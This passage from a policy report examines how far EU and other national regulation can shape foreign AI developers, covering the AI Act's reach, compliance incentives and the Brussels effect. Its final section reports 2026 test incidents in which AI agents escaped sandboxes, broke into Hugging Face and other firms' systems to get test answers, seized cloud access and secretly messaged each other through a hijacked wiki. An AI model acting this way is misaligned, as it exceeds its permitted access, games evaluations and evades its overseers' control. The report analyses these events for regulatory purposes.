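# How far one country's funding and regulation can shape global AI development

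## What gives a national authority power over a global technology

General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Developers in a handful of countries make the most capable ones, called frontier models, and sell them as online services almost everywhere. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). Most governments are therefore customers for the technology. States without a frontier developer have to govern foreign models made by companies they "cannot license or tax", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

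Public authorities try to steer AI by setting conditions for selling to their citizens, giving orders to firms on their soil, withholding things that foreign developers need, and paying for research. How much these measures change what developers do abroad depends on where the work happens and what a state may lawfully do about it.

### From chip to user

Building a frontier model requires advanced AI chips, which need logic wafers (the silicon that does the calculating), high-bandwidth memory, and packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, treats these as the three critical components, and the wafers and packaging that it counts come from one company, TSMC of Taiwan. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, also finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, although a TSMC expansion in the United States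 started work in 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records that the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory for AI systems. The main chip designers are American. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, or compute, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest.

Most of these chips end up in American data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that the United States has received 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is narrower for computing capacity of all kinds, of which an engineer quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times gives the United States 46 percent and China 21 percent (Li 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). It is wide again among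 the largest AI sites, where Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports only three Chinese entries in the top 60.

A data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company from a second and do work for a developer from a third. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and they run data centres on several continents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers rent many of the large machines remotely, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, concludes that a government that claims jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily gain control of the equipment or the data.

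Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training computation of any model, about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10²⁶), and that the top seven models all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. The ranking is incomplete, since about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest. China looks stronger in a simple count of notable models, where the *AI Index* lists 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere also develop models, but Schwab and colleagues placed both below the frontier in July 2026, using a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations taken from Californian law.

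After training a model, a developer tests and corrects it and may use it inside the company. Some models are never released. A law about sales has little effect at this stage, though things can already go wrong. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two developers each described models acting without permission against real systems and people during tests.

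Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers and customers reach it over the internet, so the provider can cut off a user, a company or a whole country. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them, and nobody can recall the copies. Hosted access through a programming interface was the most common form of release in 2025, covering 45 of the 95 notable models in the *AI Index*, and unrestricted open weights came second.

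### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers call a rule extraterritorial when it binds people or conduct outside the territory of the authority that made it. Such rules are common and often lawful. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, customary international law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, allows a state to regulate something abroad if it has a "genuine connection" to the state. The primer lists six traditional bases for a state's authority, and three of them matter most for AI.

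The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens inside its borders, such as the operation of a data centre or office, or a sale to a local user. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. American law, for instance, forbids companies with their principal place of business in the United States from bribing officials abroad. The effects principle lets a state regulate foreign conduct that has substantial consequences at home. A US federal court stated this principle in 1945 in a case against an aluminium company, and European authorities have since relied on it in competition cases against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google (Kamminga 2020, *Extraterritoriality*).

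Since people use frontier models nearly everywhere, almost any state can point to effects at home. Kamminga warns against relying too heavily on such effects. States disagree about what the effects principle contains, and fitting a recognised principle does not by itself make a claim lawful. Two states may also regulate the same developer in contradictory ways, and customary law has no rule about which prevails. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024) argues that self-determination, a people's right to govern itself, limits extraterritorial lawmaking, but acknowledges that few international lawyers dispute a state's broad authority to extend its laws abroad.

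Enforcement is much more limited. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Kamminga calls this uncontroversial. A European regulator may therefore fine a developer in California but cannot send officers there to collect. If the developer has a subsidiary, staff or a bank account in Europe, the regulator can act against those. If it has nothing there, the regulator can still block the product, penalise local firms that distribute it, or ask the developer's own government for help. The United States, for example, bans imports of fish that foreign fleets catch with methods that kill more marine mammals than American standards allow.

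EU legislators often make a local presence a condition of market entry. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) note in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that the EU AI Act requires providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it. According to Žifčák (2026) in *What Happens in Brussels Does Not Stay in Brussels*, the EU's deforestation law aims to have an accountable operator within the Union in every supply chain.

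Other governments can also resist. In 1982 the United States barred non-American firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 it penalised foreign firms that dealt in property confiscated by Cuba. Affected countries protested and passed "blocking statutes", which forbade compliance with the American rules. The United States eventually suspended enforcement.

### Four levers

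Market access power is the power to set conditions for selling to a country's users, wherever the seller is based. It rests on territory and effects, and it works on developers who want the customers. The EU has the best-known record of using it, and its rules have spread abroad through firms and through imitation by other states, a process called the "Brussels effect". Few other governments have tried to use this power on model developers. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and none outside the EU placed a binding duty on a developer to evaluate its model. Schwab and colleagues also present the case of the analyst Anton Leicht, who doubts that market access power still works at all. On his account, Europe and others could once regulate foreign technology because few people in power paid attention,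 but Washington now regards AI development as a matter of sovereignty. Leicht would have these states govern how people use AI, not how it is created.

Home jurisdiction is a government's legal power over a developer whose company, staff or computers are in its country. The government can both make rules for the developer and enforce them directly. It can demand documents, inspect a laboratory or stop a training run before anything is sold. It can also decide what foreigners can use, as the US government did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models. For frontier models, this power belongs almost entirely to the United States and China. It does not extend to competitors abroad, and a home government may not want to slow its own industry.

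Some countries without a frontier developer have supply control, which is power over an input that developers elsewhere need. Taiwan, with its chip factories, and South Korea, with its memory plants, are the clearest examples. The United States also has supply control, through chip design, and has used it against China since 2022. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) judge this kind of control valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable where AI most threatens a country's standing. Supply control weakens as substitutes appear, but there are few at present. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

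A government does not need jurisdiction over developers to influence them through funding. It can pay for research, attach conditions to its grants and publish the results for developers everywhere. It cannot easily outspend the industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that the largest American technology companies will put some $670 billion into computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Universities, the usual recipients of research grants, produced one notable model on their own in 2025, compared with 87 from companies. Public money is therefore more likely to make a difference in work that companies neglect, such as independent testing. However, other countries can use the findings without paying for them, a problem that Britain's institute faces.

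### How a developer can respond

A developer that faces a strict rule in one market can follow it everywhere, make a separate version for that market, or leave. It will tend to follow the rule everywhere when maintaining two versions would cost more than looser standards elsewhere would save, and it will leave when compliance would cost more than the firm earns in that market.

Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI developers will follow EU rules worldwide or only in Europe. When the EU's data-protection law took effect, firms rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and keeping a second, weaker set for other countries made no economic sense. AI may be easier to divide by region, because the main cost is building the model. A developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures.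 Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would be expensive enough to make the code a worldwide baseline. Both sides can be right about different duties, since a developer can easily limit documents to one region but not changes to how a model is trained or secured.

Courts can also decide whether a rule applies abroad. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that the "right to be forgotten", under which people can have search results about themselves removed, required search engines to remove them only within the EU. The software equivalent is geoblocking, or switching off a service or feature only for users in certain countries.

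A firm can avoid a country's rules without leaving its market entirely. Yew and colleagues describe firms that obey the letter of a law while arranging to fall outside it, for example by keeping a system and its output away from the EU market. After the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to get similar plants that the legal definition did not cover. Most of their examples come from other industries because firms had barely begun to respond to the AI Act in 2025. They cite costs of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance and fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, which suggests that paperwork alone would not drive a frontier developer away.

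### Diffusion and leakage

Cross-border diffusion is the movement of models, methods, chips, staff and safety knowledge from one country to others. Much of it happens as researchers publish papers and change jobs. Some of it happens against a developer's wishes, as in distillation, where one developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The same papers and people that spread dangerous abilities also spread ways to test models, accounts of how they fail, and fixes. Secrecy slows the spread of all of these. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, which the *AI Index* says makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results, audit the work or check safety claims. A government that closes these channels to slow a rival may therefore also keep the rival from making its models safer.

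Leakage is the part of a regulated activity that moves to, or continues in, places the rule does not reach. Smuggling is the crudest kind; Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2025. Leakage can also be lawful, as when a developer trains its next model in another country or a foreign competitor carries on as before. How much leakage matters depends on the rule's aim. A ban meant to protect a country's own children can succeed even if the same product is sold freely abroad, but a rule against building a dangerous kind of model fails if one capable developer elsewhere builds it.

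A national authority's influence abroad can be judged by who changed what, in which countries, and which activities escaped its control and were left for other governments to stop. The text of a law, or a company's promise to respect it, is poor evidence of that influence. A developer that alters its service for one country's users gives those users protection, but the authority has shaped AI development beyond its borders if the developer alters how it trains, tests or releases a model for everyone.

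## The EU AI Act: using a large market to set rules for foreign developers

The European Union passed its Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, describes it in its overview *AI Act* as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world. Almost every frontier developer is American or Chinese, so the EU has to rely on its power over access to its market.

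The Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and the mass scraping of faces from the internet for recognition databases. Systems for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, must meet strict requirements. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models. Under the Act, a model is the trained AI itself and a system is a product that contains it, so OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The rules for systems extend further abroad than the rules for models.

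### Whom the Act binds

The Act can apply to a company that has no office in Europe. *Article 2*, in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers importers, distributors and EU-based deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use AI in their work. It applies to foreign providers and deployers of a system if people in the EU use its output.

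The rule on output stops companies from avoiding the Act by having high-risk systems run abroad. *Recital 22*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes a European company that hires a foreign contractor. The company could, for instance, send job applications to the contractor, who would rank them with a high-risk system and send back only the ranking. The system would never enter the EU. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, but Article 2 requires only that the output be used there. If a client passed results on to Europe without telling the contractor, the contractor would fall outside the first wording but within the second. Since the article has legal force and the preamble only guides its interpretation, a cautious foreign firm has to assume that the wider rule applies.

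The rule on output matters less for frontier developers because it applies to systems rather than models. Duties on a model begin when its provider places it on the EU market, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets that phrase broadly. Offering the model through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an app is enough. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's interpretation is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

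The Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses, or models that exist only for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, a gap that became important when laboratory models caused incidents in 2026.

### What model developers must do

The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, its provider must:

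- keep technical documentation, including test results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting owners who have reserved their rights;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, do not need a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

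Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines as risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale through the products that use the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training computation is about 94 times that threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt providers from these duties. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it would open the weights, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta's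 new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the open-source exemption does not cover frontier models.

Because the threshold is measured in calculations, a developer can predict when a model will cross it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. But computation is only a proxy for danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate models below the threshold and requires it to adjust the threshold as technology changes. Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely take on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

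### Penalties and dates

Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission can impose the fine for breaking the rules intentionally or through negligence, withholding documents, or refusing access to a model it wants to evaluate. The often-quoted maximum of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover applies to banned practices, according to *CHAPTER XII*, a copy of the penalty rules from the law firm Hannes Snellman. Losing the market could cost a developer more than the fine. The Commission has also been able to restrict access to a model since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

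The timetable has changed since the Act passed. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of those rules would have applied. Some news reports from 2026 still give the old date. The legislators explained the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and of national supervisors. They left the dates for general-purpose models alone. The main dates, from the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* and the Commission's guidance, are:

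| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers; duties to disclose chatbots and mark AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking the output of older systems |
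| 2 August 2027 | Duties on models that reached the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

High-risk systems already on the market when the Act's requirements for them begin to apply mostly stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. A foreign supplier therefore has some reason to launch early and change little afterward.

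### Why a European rule might spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the theory in a 2020 book of that name. Bradford argues that a jurisdiction can set rules for the world without anyone's agreement if five conditions hold. It needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must concern something that cannot easily move away, which is why rules about consumers spread abroad more easily than rules about capital. Finally, a firm's conduct must be hard to divide between markets, so that following one standard everywhere costs less than keeping several.

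The EU clearly meets the first condition, a large market. Alex Engler's 2022 Brookings analysis of the proposed Act, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, put that market at 450 million consumers. The Act is also strict by international standards, although the Omnibus shows that the political will behind it can weaken. A developer cannot avoid the rules by moving its headquarters and still keep its European customers, because those customers will not move with it.

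The EU's capacity to enforce the Act is more doubtful. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission gained its powers, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National supervision, on which the high-risk rules depend, was further behind. Only eight member states had notified their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's AI Office did act quickly once it could, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, campaigners and researchers were still urging EU leaders to follow those requests with evaluations, fines and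 removal from the market. Their open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They separated the de facto effect, where firms change products they sell outside the EU, from the de jure effect, where other governments adopt similar laws. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the Act, and that the de facto effect was especially likely among large American companies with high-risk systems. Nobody can properly test that prediction yet, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

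### A firm's choice in numbers

Bradford's last condition, divisibility, determines whether a firm that stays in Europe also applies the rule in other countries. Suppose a developer earns a profit of 100 in the EU and 300 elsewhere, and complying with a European rule costs it 10. It can leave the EU, or it can comply in one of two ways. Building a separate version for the EU costs another 30. Applying the rule to customers everywhere costs another 20, because the product becomes slower or less attractive to them.

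| Choice | Calculation | Rule costs 20 elsewhere | Rule costs 50 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule worldwide | 400 − 10 − cost elsewhere | 370 | 340 |
| Make a separate EU version | 400 − 10 − 30 | 360 | 360 |
| Leave the EU | 300 | 300 | 300 |

With the first set of costs, the developer applies the rule everywhere, because that costs 10 less than making two versions. If applying it outside the EU costs 50, the developer makes two versions, and users outside Europe see no change. In both cases, the developer stays in the EU market.

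The size of the European market does not affect the choice between the first two rows, because doubling it to 200 would raise both by the same amount. A large market keeps the developer from leaving, but does not by itself make the rule spread beyond Europe. EU politicians who cite the number of European consumers as proof of worldwide influence therefore still need to explain why developers would apply the rule elsewhere.

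A developer might also ignore the rule. Suppose its worldwide turnover is 1,000, so the maximum fine of 3 percent is 30, and the Commission bars it from the EU market if it catches the violation. The developer ends up with 270 if it is caught and 400 if it isn't. Complying worldwide would leave it with 370, so ignoring the rule is more profitable on average when the chance of getting caught is below about 23 percent. This crude example leaves out damage to reputation, but it shows how the AI Office's staffing, by changing the chance of detection, affects the behaviour of developers outside the EU.

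### Rules on training, outputs and paperwork

Confining a rule about training to one region is expensive. If European law leads a developer to exclude certain books or images from its training data, a separate European version means paying for a second training run. In the example above, splitting might then cost several hundred instead of 30. The same reasoning applies to security against theft, because the weights are the same wherever the customers live, and to tests of dangerous abilities, because a developer that has tested a model for Europe knows the result for everyone.

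Rules on outputs and features apply after training, when most of the money has already been spent. A developer can add a filter or a warning to the same model for European users alone, or switch off a feature by country, as several did in response to national bans. Documents are even easier to limit to the EU, except for the public summary of training content, which writers elsewhere can also read once it is online.

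The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Some output rules take so little work to follow that developers apply them everywhere. Engler expected websites worldwide to tell visitors that a chatbot is a machine, because the notice is easy to add, though apps that already differ by country might show it only in Europe. Developers may also end up marking AI-generated content worldwide. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on it, according to 高, and OpenAI says it now uses both digital content credentials and an invisible watermark, including for audio. But a training rule can be so costly to apply worldwide that a developer offers Europe an older model or none at all.

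The Act requires developers to document, test and secure their models, disclose information about them, and respect copyright, but it mostly does not specify how to train them. The duty to reduce systemic risks is its clearest way to influence the models themselves, but even then a developer may add safeguards around a model instead of changing it.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act's duties on models are general, and the EU filled in the detail with a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the code to 10 July 2025 and describes its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Companies that sign can show compliance by following the code, while those that don't are still bound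 by the Act and must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. In the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not fully complied as acting in good faith. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are not on the list either.

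Most leading American developers signed the code, which is evidence that the European market matters to them. It is weaker evidence that they changed their models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frameworks for managing severe risks before the code existed, and some of its safety chapter resembles what they already did. For such companies, the code's main effect may be to make existing commitments harder to abandon. A company could once drop a commitment in a blog post, but that commitment is now part of its case to a regulator that can fine it. The companies whose practices least resembled the code would have had to change the most, and several of them did not sign.

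### Products that came late or not at all

Developers can also treat Europe separately by launching there later. Meta's personal agent, which books trips and finds products, reached American users on 8 September 2026, according to StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced on 7 December that the agent had become available in the EU. In the worked example, a three-month delay would forgo about a quarter of a year's European profit, or 25. A firm would accept that loss much more readily than the loss of the whole market.

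Such delays can have causes other than the AI Act. Large platforms in Europe must also follow laws on personal data, competition and online content, and companies stagger launches for commercial reasons. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. Later in 2024 Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 withheld the rights to its image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU. Both decisions came before the AI Act's duties on models applied. They show that threats to withhold products from Europe are credible, though Apple's delay was temporary.

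### Companies that cite the Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined the public disclosures of 2,973 firms around the world. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 13 percent of them had a formal framework for governing AI. Of the firms with a framework, 53 percent referred to the Act, and 47 percent of those that referred to it had their headquarters outside the EU.

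The last figure, which made the headline, is a share of a small subset of the sample. Thirteen percent of the 2,973 firms is about 386, of which some 205 cite the Act. Roughly 96 of those, or about 3 percent of the sample, are based outside the EU. American companies make up 35 percent of this foreign group, or around 34 firms, and more than half of these are in information technology. The Foundation called the effect "not yet broad-based" and found it concentrated where companies have most to gain from alignment.

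The Act binds foreign companies that sell AI in Europe or whose systems produce output for use there, so having headquarters elsewhere does not establish Hajdari's claim that the foreign firms have no legal obligation to follow it. An American software company that mentions the Act may be reporting on a law that applies to it. To show a Brussels effect, a study would have to find that the Act changed how the company treats its customers in places like Texas or Japan, and a citation in a governance document cannot show that. Practice also seems to lag behind the documents. Only 12.4 percent of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it.

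### What the sceptics expected

In a Brookings analysis, Engler predicted that the Act would have a limited global effect. Engler expected it to have worldwide influence on AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices or industrial robots, because manufacturers save money by running one production line. However, foreign companies and governments would help write the technical standards that specify what the rules require, so Europe would not set them alone. For AI in areas such as hiring and education, Engler distinguished platforms from local software. LinkedIn's recommendation systems learn from a single worldwide network of users, so they would be hard to split by country. A contractor that builds a separate CV-screening tool for each client, however, can follow the Act for European clients and skip the expensive requirements for the rest.

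General-purpose models, which Engler's analysis did not cover, do not fit fully into either category. The trained model resembles LinkedIn in that everyone uses the same version, while the products built on it resemble the CV tools because developers and their customers adapt them to different countries and clients. Engler's reasoning therefore suggests that the Act would affect how developers test and secure a model much more than how the model behaves in apps used outside the EU. Most of Engler's other predictions, like those of Siegmann and Anderljung, remain untested because the high-risk rules were postponed.

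Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, worry that countries and firms that follow the Act may import its narrower way of protecting people, and so weaken the EU's wider aims abroad. The Act borrows its structure from product-safety law, which suits machines and toys better than it suits fundamental rights. The objection accepts that European rules spread. It applies more to high-risk systems than to frontier models, whose risks of accidents and misuse are closer to the dangers that product-safety law was meant to prevent.

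Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the Act can work as a finished global standard, and looks instead to a process in which authorities set broad goals, test ways to meet them and revise the rules as they learn. Events since then fit this picture fairly well. The code of practice spells out the duties on models, the Commission can change the compute threshold, and legislators revised the timetable within two years of the Act's entry into force. A developer has less reason to redesign its worldwide operations to fit a rule that may soon change, though it may have more reason to stay in contact with the people writing it.

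### The burden on poorer countries

If companies everywhere follow European rules, those rules affect people who cannot vote in Europe. Critics call this regulatory imperialism. They argue that European priorities displace local ones, and that exporters in poorer countries must pay to comply with rules that suit rich states with large administrations. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* makes a similar argument based on self-determination.

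Bradford replies that the EU doesn't force anyone to sell there, and that foreign governments can still make their own laws. Users in countries without a capable regulator may also benefit when a developer makes its product safer for everyone, even though they don't help fund the AI Office.

The reply is stronger for frontier models than for small exporters. Few developers in poorer countries will train a model with 10²⁵ calculations, and those who adapt an existing model usually don't take on a provider's duties. But an outsourcing firm in Kenya or the Philippines that screens job applicants for a European client could fall under the rule on output. If compliance costs more than the firm earns from that client, it loses the business to a larger competitor that can spread the cost over many clients. Being free to leave the European market does little to help a firm whose main customer is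 Europe. The Omnibus extends reliefs for smaller companies, but these only lighten the burden of rules that others designed. Consulting the affected exporters on technical standards, and paying for some of their compliance work, would answer the complaint more directly.

### How many states have copied it

No country outside the EU appears to have enacted the whole Act. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt single-market laws under a treaty rather than by choosing to imitate them. Partial borrowing is more common and harder to count. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, singles out "high-impact" uses of AI and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. Both provisions have counterparts in the EU law.

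Other countries have hardly begun to copy the EU's rules on frontier models, as the lack of binding evaluation duties in Schwab and colleagues' survey suggests. This may partly be because company practice usually takes time to influence foreign law. Engler argues that multinational firms that have standardised on a European rule lobby other governments against conflicting rules, which encourages those governments to adopt the European one. That process had years to work for data protection, whereas the duties on AI models became enforceable only in August 2026. A government considering copying the high-risk rules has also just seen the EU postpone them.

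The lack of similar laws elsewhere matters most for developers who can do without European customers. They would face the same duties only if the United States and China imposed equivalent rules at home. The EU is seeking such rules through negotiation instead of waiting for other countries to copy the Act. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, it renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity in the new Congress but expected the talks to take time.

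## The 2026 laboratory incidents: can the EU reach models that are not on sale?

The EU's power over foreign developers depends on whether they want to sell in Europe. Between July and September 2026, three American developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during internal tests. OpenAI had never released the model that played the largest part in the best-known case, so it was unclear whether the AI Act gave the EU any authority over it.

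### What happened in the tests

Developers test whether their models could carry out cyberattacks, normally inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for open-weight models and datasets, disclosed a break-in to its systems by an AI agent, a program that takes a series of actions without a person directing each one. Five days later OpenAI announced that the intruders were agents running on two of its models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do. The agents escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

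They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also got into OpenAI's infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen models reaching the internet. Staff who received a second alert on 27 June decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

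By September two more OpenAI incidents were public. In May its models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In the spring its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the wiki, and OpenAI confirmed their finding on 5 September.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Google disclosed on 18 September that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies after finding information online and guessing credentials, as Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

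The Hugging Face case is the hardest for European law. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to an "internal-only research model" about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model that was also involved. OpenAI's technical report gives the research model the "broadest confirmed role" in the incident. If OpenAI had been selling that model in Europe, the Commission could have demanded changes to it or had it withdrawn, but an internal model has no European sales to stop.

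### The case that the Act does not apply

Under product-safety law, which the Act follows, a manufacturer's duties generally start when it first makes a product available on the market. The Act's exclusion for research and testing, in Article 2(8), lasts until a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the exclusion covers an unreleased model in an internal evaluation and because the duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55, falls on providers of models already on the market.

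Küsters calls the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Other industries have avoided such a gap. In aviation, for example, independent investigators examine crashes of test flights as well as those of certified aircraft.

The Commission reads its powers more widely. It told Soares that a provider must assess and reduce an advanced model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) described this position a year before the incidents.

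However, the Commission's answer may not settle the matter. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, separates two questions: what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act covers, and whether the Act covers a model that the provider only ever uses itself. The Commission's lifecycle rule answers the first. If a developer trains a model in January and sells it in Europe in September, the Commission can ask what happened in between. But if the developer never sells the model, there is no sale to bring the earlier months under the law, and a developer may not yet know during testing whether it will sell the model.

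### How internal use could count

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, argues that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the legal reasoning in full. It relies on the Act's distinction between a model and a system that contains it:

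1. The Act covers anyone who puts an AI system into service in the EU, and its definition of that phrase includes supplying a system "for own use".
2. Developers seldom use a bare model. They build it into a system, such as a coding agent, and give that system tools and permissions.
3. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and then puts the system into service, has also placed the model on the market.
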